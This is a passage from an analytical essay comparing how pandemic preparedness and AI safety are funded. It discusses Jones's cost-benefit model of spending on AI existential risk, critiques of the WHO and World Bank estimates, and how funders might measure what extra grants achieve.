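Brown, Bell and colleagues (2024) dispute the estimate in *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness*, arguing that the main studies rely on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The WHO and World Bank did base their figures partly on earlier work by a G20 panel and the consultancy McKinsey. Brown and colleagues also warn that the proposed spending would take 25% to 55% of current health aid, possibly leaving less for diseases that already kill many people. The Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that opposed Covid lockdowns, supported their research. This is a reason for caution, but readers can check the circular references themselves.

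The nearest counterpart for AI comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, who uses standard economic methods. American policymakers commonly value a life at about $10m, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone over the next two decades, and that spending 1% more on safety would reduce that chance by 0.01% of its level. He multiplies the three numbers:

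0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Spending about 1.8% of national income a year could therefore be worthwhile, even without counting future generations. In a fuller version of the model, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American national income is over $310bn a year.

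Jones's $310bn is an estimate of what AI safety would be worth, whereas the WHO and World Bank reached their $10.5bn by pricing a list of work. Nobody has drawn up a list of AI safety work that would cost $310bn. Comparing the two figures would therefore exaggerate how much more money AI safety could use.

Applying Jones's simple formula to both risks gives a fairer comparison. The pandemic model implies a 40% to 49% chance of another event like Covid within 20 years. With a death rate of 0.3%, a person's risk of dying in one is 0.12% to 0.15%, compared with the 1% that Jones assumes for AI. If spending reduced both risks equally well, AI safety would warrant about seven to eight times as much money as pandemics, but governments jointly spend far more on pandemics. This supports the claim that AI safety is underfunded better than the gap alone does, but it depends on the guess of 1% and on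 assuming that spending is equally effective for both risks.

### Evidence on the next dollar

A donor choosing between the fields has to compare what another $10m would achieve in each. Extra money may go further in a neglected field, because small budgets often leave the best opportunities unfunded. But a field may also be small because it has few trained researchers or few projects worth funding. If another $10m would save 1,000 lives through laboratories and 500 through alignment research, the laboratories are the better choice, however much they have already received.

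Jones's result also depends on valuing a life at $10m. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post that claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, noted that some charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper. *The non-EA argument* replies that $10m is what a life is worth to a rich country, while $5,000 is what it costs to save one. The reply is correct, but a government dividing a fixed aid budget still has to consider the cheaper option.

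The superforecasters' 2.13% implies 17 million expected deaths from AI. To match the charities, $10m of alignment research would have to prevent 2,000 of those deaths, or reduce the risk by about one part in 8,500. To meet the test of $10m per life, it would have to prevent only one, a reduction of one part in 17 million. A grant could easily meet the $10m test without matching the charities.

Funders could begin to measure the effect of their grants by choosing at random among proposals that reviewers rated about equally. They could then check whether the funded teams found hidden faults in AI models more often than the unfunded ones, and whether AI developers adopted their methods. Larger funding rounds would show whether extra money attracts new researchers or mainly raises the pay of existing ones. Estimating the resulting change in the risk of catastrophe would still require judgement,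 because no experiment can observe that risk directly.

Health funders have better measures but face a similar problem. Basu reports that the share of countries meeting a standard for detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks rose from 14% to 52%. As with the outside money, it is unclear how much of that improvement the Pandemic Fund caused. Its next $10m could also achieve less if the first grants went to the countries that could improve most quickly.
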